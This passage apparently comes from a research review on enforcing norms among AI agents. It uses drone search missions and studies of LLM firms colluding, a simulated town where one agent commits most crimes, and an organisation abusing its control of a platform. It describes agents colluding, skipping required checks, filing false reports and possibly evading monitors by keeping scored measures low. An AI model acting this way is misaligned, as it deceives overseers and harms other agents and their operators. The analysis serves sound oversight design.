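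All three environments are competitive, so the results are weaker evidence about teams whose members share a goal. Language models played the users in two of them, and a language model also judged which agents had actually broken a norm. This judge agreed with a stronger model on 81 to 89% of the agents and tended to miss violations. Agents that the platform removed early had less time to break a norm, so some bad agents may have counted as compliant.

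The scores also measure whether the platform removed the right agents. They don't show whether the threat of removal made the remaining agents behave better.

### What a penalty has to take away

*Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) tested that more directly. In its simulated market, two firms run by language models repeatedly chose how much of each of two products to make. The firms could earn more by dividing the market so that each dominated one product. In one version, a program monitored the published quantities and responded to signs of such a division with a warning, then fines of 35%, 75% and 100% of a round's profit, and finally a suspension. A firm could also earn back its good standing.

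| Rules | Runs with severe collusion |
|---|---|
| None | 50.0% |
| A written ban in the prompt | 44.4% |
| Warnings, fines and suspensions | 5.6% |

Each row covers 90 runs. The written ban made no reliable difference, while the sanctions reduced average collusion in all six combinations of models. The program issued 427 fines but only 12 suspensions, so most of the effect came from the milder steps. However, it also told the firms their status every round and how to recover, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the fines from the effect of the notices. The program also looked for collusion using some of the same measures that the researchers used to score it, so firms that learned to keep those measures low might have colluded in some other way.

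Penalties were much less effective in *Guardrails Between Agents* (Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin, 2026). Ten agents, all running on one Grok model, lived in a simulated town where they could punch or intimidate each other, steal, or set fire to buildings. Victims and witnesses could report these crimes, and a proven report led to a sanction. One agent, Anchor, had instructions in its profile to "manufacture productive conflict". When agents could file reports from anywhere, Anchor committed 233 of the 272 crimes and received 54 of the 57 sanctions. The median gap between a sanction and the same agent's next crime was one hour of game time.

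Better proof may have deterred agents other than Anchor. With a signed record of every action, the town proved 92% of reports, compared with 42% when it relied on witnesses, and these agents committed 11 crimes instead of 28. The prompt also told the agents that proof was certain, which could by itself explain the drop in crimes.

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues give a condition that helps to explain why the two experiments came out so differently. A penalty deters a self-interested agent if

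p × S ≥ gain

where p is the probability that a breach leads to the penalty and S is the expected loss from it. By Hyland-Wood and colleagues' own rough calculation, an intimidation earned 80 points of influence and a proven report cost 210. Victims and witnesses reported only about a third of crimes, so the expected loss was at most 69 points and crime still paid. The penalty would have had to exceed about 240 points. Even that might not have stopped Anchor, whose goal was conflict and not influence. The firms were told to maximise profit, and the fines took profit away.

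A penalty for drone A must affect something its software is designed to achieve. If the software plans routes to photograph as much ground as possible, losing ten minutes of flight works as a penalty because it reduces the area the drone can photograph. A bad mark in a log has no such effect unless someone uses the log to decide what the drone may do next.

### Agents that exist for one task

Many AI agents exist only until they finish one task. Suppose drone A's planning software creates a subagent to choose a landing site, and the subagent skips a required check and then shuts down. A fine or a bad reputation can't deter it, because it will no longer exist when the penalty takes effect.

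*How to Count AIs* (2026) argues that AI agents can respond to incentives even if they have no desires, because an agent only has to act in ways that tend to bring about its goals. The market experiment supports this argument, but it doesn't show that a penalty would influence the subagent, whose goal is complete before the penalty begins. Blycha and colleagues, who want agents to narrow one another's standing after a verified breach, acknowledge that nobody knows whether signals of disapproval change an agent's later conduct. They add that the effect may differ for a subagent created for a single task.

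One option is to remove the agent's authority instead of trying to deter it. *Deliberative Curation* (2026), a protocol for knowledge bases that many agents edit, treats its sanctions this way when an agent keeps no memory. Limiting how often the agent may act slows the damage even if the agent learns nothing from the limit. This wouldn't affect a subagent that has already shut down.

The penalty can also fall on the operator, who remains after an agent is gone and can change the next agent's instructions. Ruan and Zhang (2026), in *AgentCity*, propose that operators deposit a stake and that every subagent inherit a link to the owner of the agent that created it. An operator has no financial reason to cheat if the expected penalty (the chance of detection times the amount forfeited) exceeds the profit. If a breach earns 100 euros, the chance of detection is 50% and the operator forfeits half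 the stake, the stake must be more than 400 euros. An operator who is willing to pay the penalty can still cheat. Fairness is also a concern, since *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) warns that such penalties can punish organisations for behaviour they never programmed.

A lasting identity would make reputation matter again. Without one, a developer whose "Model A" has a bad record can release a nearly identical "Model A.1" with a clean record. This would easily defeat EscRepVote, where a newcomer's reputation drops from 2/3 to 1/3 if its first report is false but returns to 2/3 if it rejoins under a new name. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) discusses non-transferable identities and systems in which new agents inherit their creator's reputation.

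*Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) models when reputation is enough to deter cheating. An agent gains by cheating if what it can take immediately is worth more than the future business it loses plus the cost of starting again. A good reputation increases what the agent loses by cheating, but it also attracts larger jobs, from which the agent can take more. A stake adds to that loss, but it can also make honest work more expensive.

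A penalty can't deter an agent with no future, so the objection holds against penalties. It is weaker against enforcement in general, because enforcement can also target whoever decides whether and how to create the next agent. For the landing subagent, the contract could require the check before the landing command goes through, and record a skipped check against drone A and its operator. A physical drone's record is harder to escape, because replacing an aircraft costs far more than renaming a program.

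### Separating rules, actions and judgments

Penalties are of little use if the operator of the offending drone also judges the reports. Ruan (2026), in *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract*, argues that today's agent systems have this problem because the same agents plan, act and evaluate the results. Ruan proposes dividing these jobs among independent branches.

In Ruan and Zhang's version, agents vote on rules for particular tasks, within limits set by people. Software carries out the tasks under those rules, and people judge disputes. The response to a breach rises from a warning to the loss of part of the stake, then to a freeze that stops the agent. A panel of at least five people can order or lift a freeze. Nobody may judge a case that involves their own agent, and a two-thirds majority can penalise a panel member.

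If an agent's behaviour looks abnormal, software can also freeze the agent without waiting for the panel. This protects the system when the panel is slow, but a false alarm stops an innocent agent until the panel responds.

So far this is mainly a design, which Ruan illustrates with an imagined financial settlement across several countries. Ruan and Zhang plan an experiment with 200 agents over 200 rounds, but had not yet chosen the language model. A program with fixed rules will stand in for the human judges, so the experiment won't show how well real panels decide. The market experiment did test escalating warnings, fines and suspensions, but with two firms and a program as the only judge.

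Hyland-Wood and colleagues tested one part of the idea, that nobody should judge their own case. They divided the town's agents among three organisations and let one of them run the platform. When that organisation cheated, it let its own agents commit 71 crimes, rejected all 42 complaints about them and upheld all 55 false reports it filed against innocent agents. In another version, an action needed the approval of every organisation except the one whose agent proposed it, and the accused's organisation had no say in the decision on a report. The same cheating then led to no crimes and no false convictions.

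The researchers developed the protocol they were testing, scripted the cheating, and expected this result from the design. They didn't test two organisations cheating together. The cheating organisation never blocked the others' legitimate actions, although a rule requiring everyone's approval would have let it do so. In a search mission, such a rule could let one company ground another's drones by refusing every command.

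### What a report should be able to do

Clause 5 of the search contract lets the operator take control of a drone after a report. Ending the reported drone's authority at once would save time, but it would let either drone end the other's flight with one message. If a rival company owned drone B and was paid for each sector it photographed, the company would have a reason to send that message about drone A. Drone B could also send it by mistake if its sensors were faulty.

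A safer rule would have a report trigger a short hold and a check. Drone A would hover for up to 30 seconds while the operator compared its position with radar or its video. If the operator confirmed the breach, drone A would lose its authority. Otherwise it would resume its search. With this rule, drone A would lose half a minute of searching to a false report at 13:20, instead of the 40 minutes it had left. For a more dangerous breach, such as flying low over a crowd, the drone should move away and land unless the operator clears it.

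Drone B could still keep drone A hovering by sending one false report after another. A reliability score could prevent this by taking away drone B's power to impose a hold once two of its reports have been rejected. The operator should still receive drone B's reports, because a drone that has been wrong twice may be the only one to see a real emergency. Drone B also shouldn't be given drone A's sector, or the payment for it, as a result of its own report.

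Reporters may need protection too. In the simulated town, offenders committed 32 crimes against agents that had reported them, even after agents could report from anywhere. Ye and Steinhardt's platform didn't tell agents who had reported them, but in a team of two drones, the reported drone could infer who did. For such a team, the contract would have to forbid retaliation and let the operator, not the reported drone, decide who flies where.
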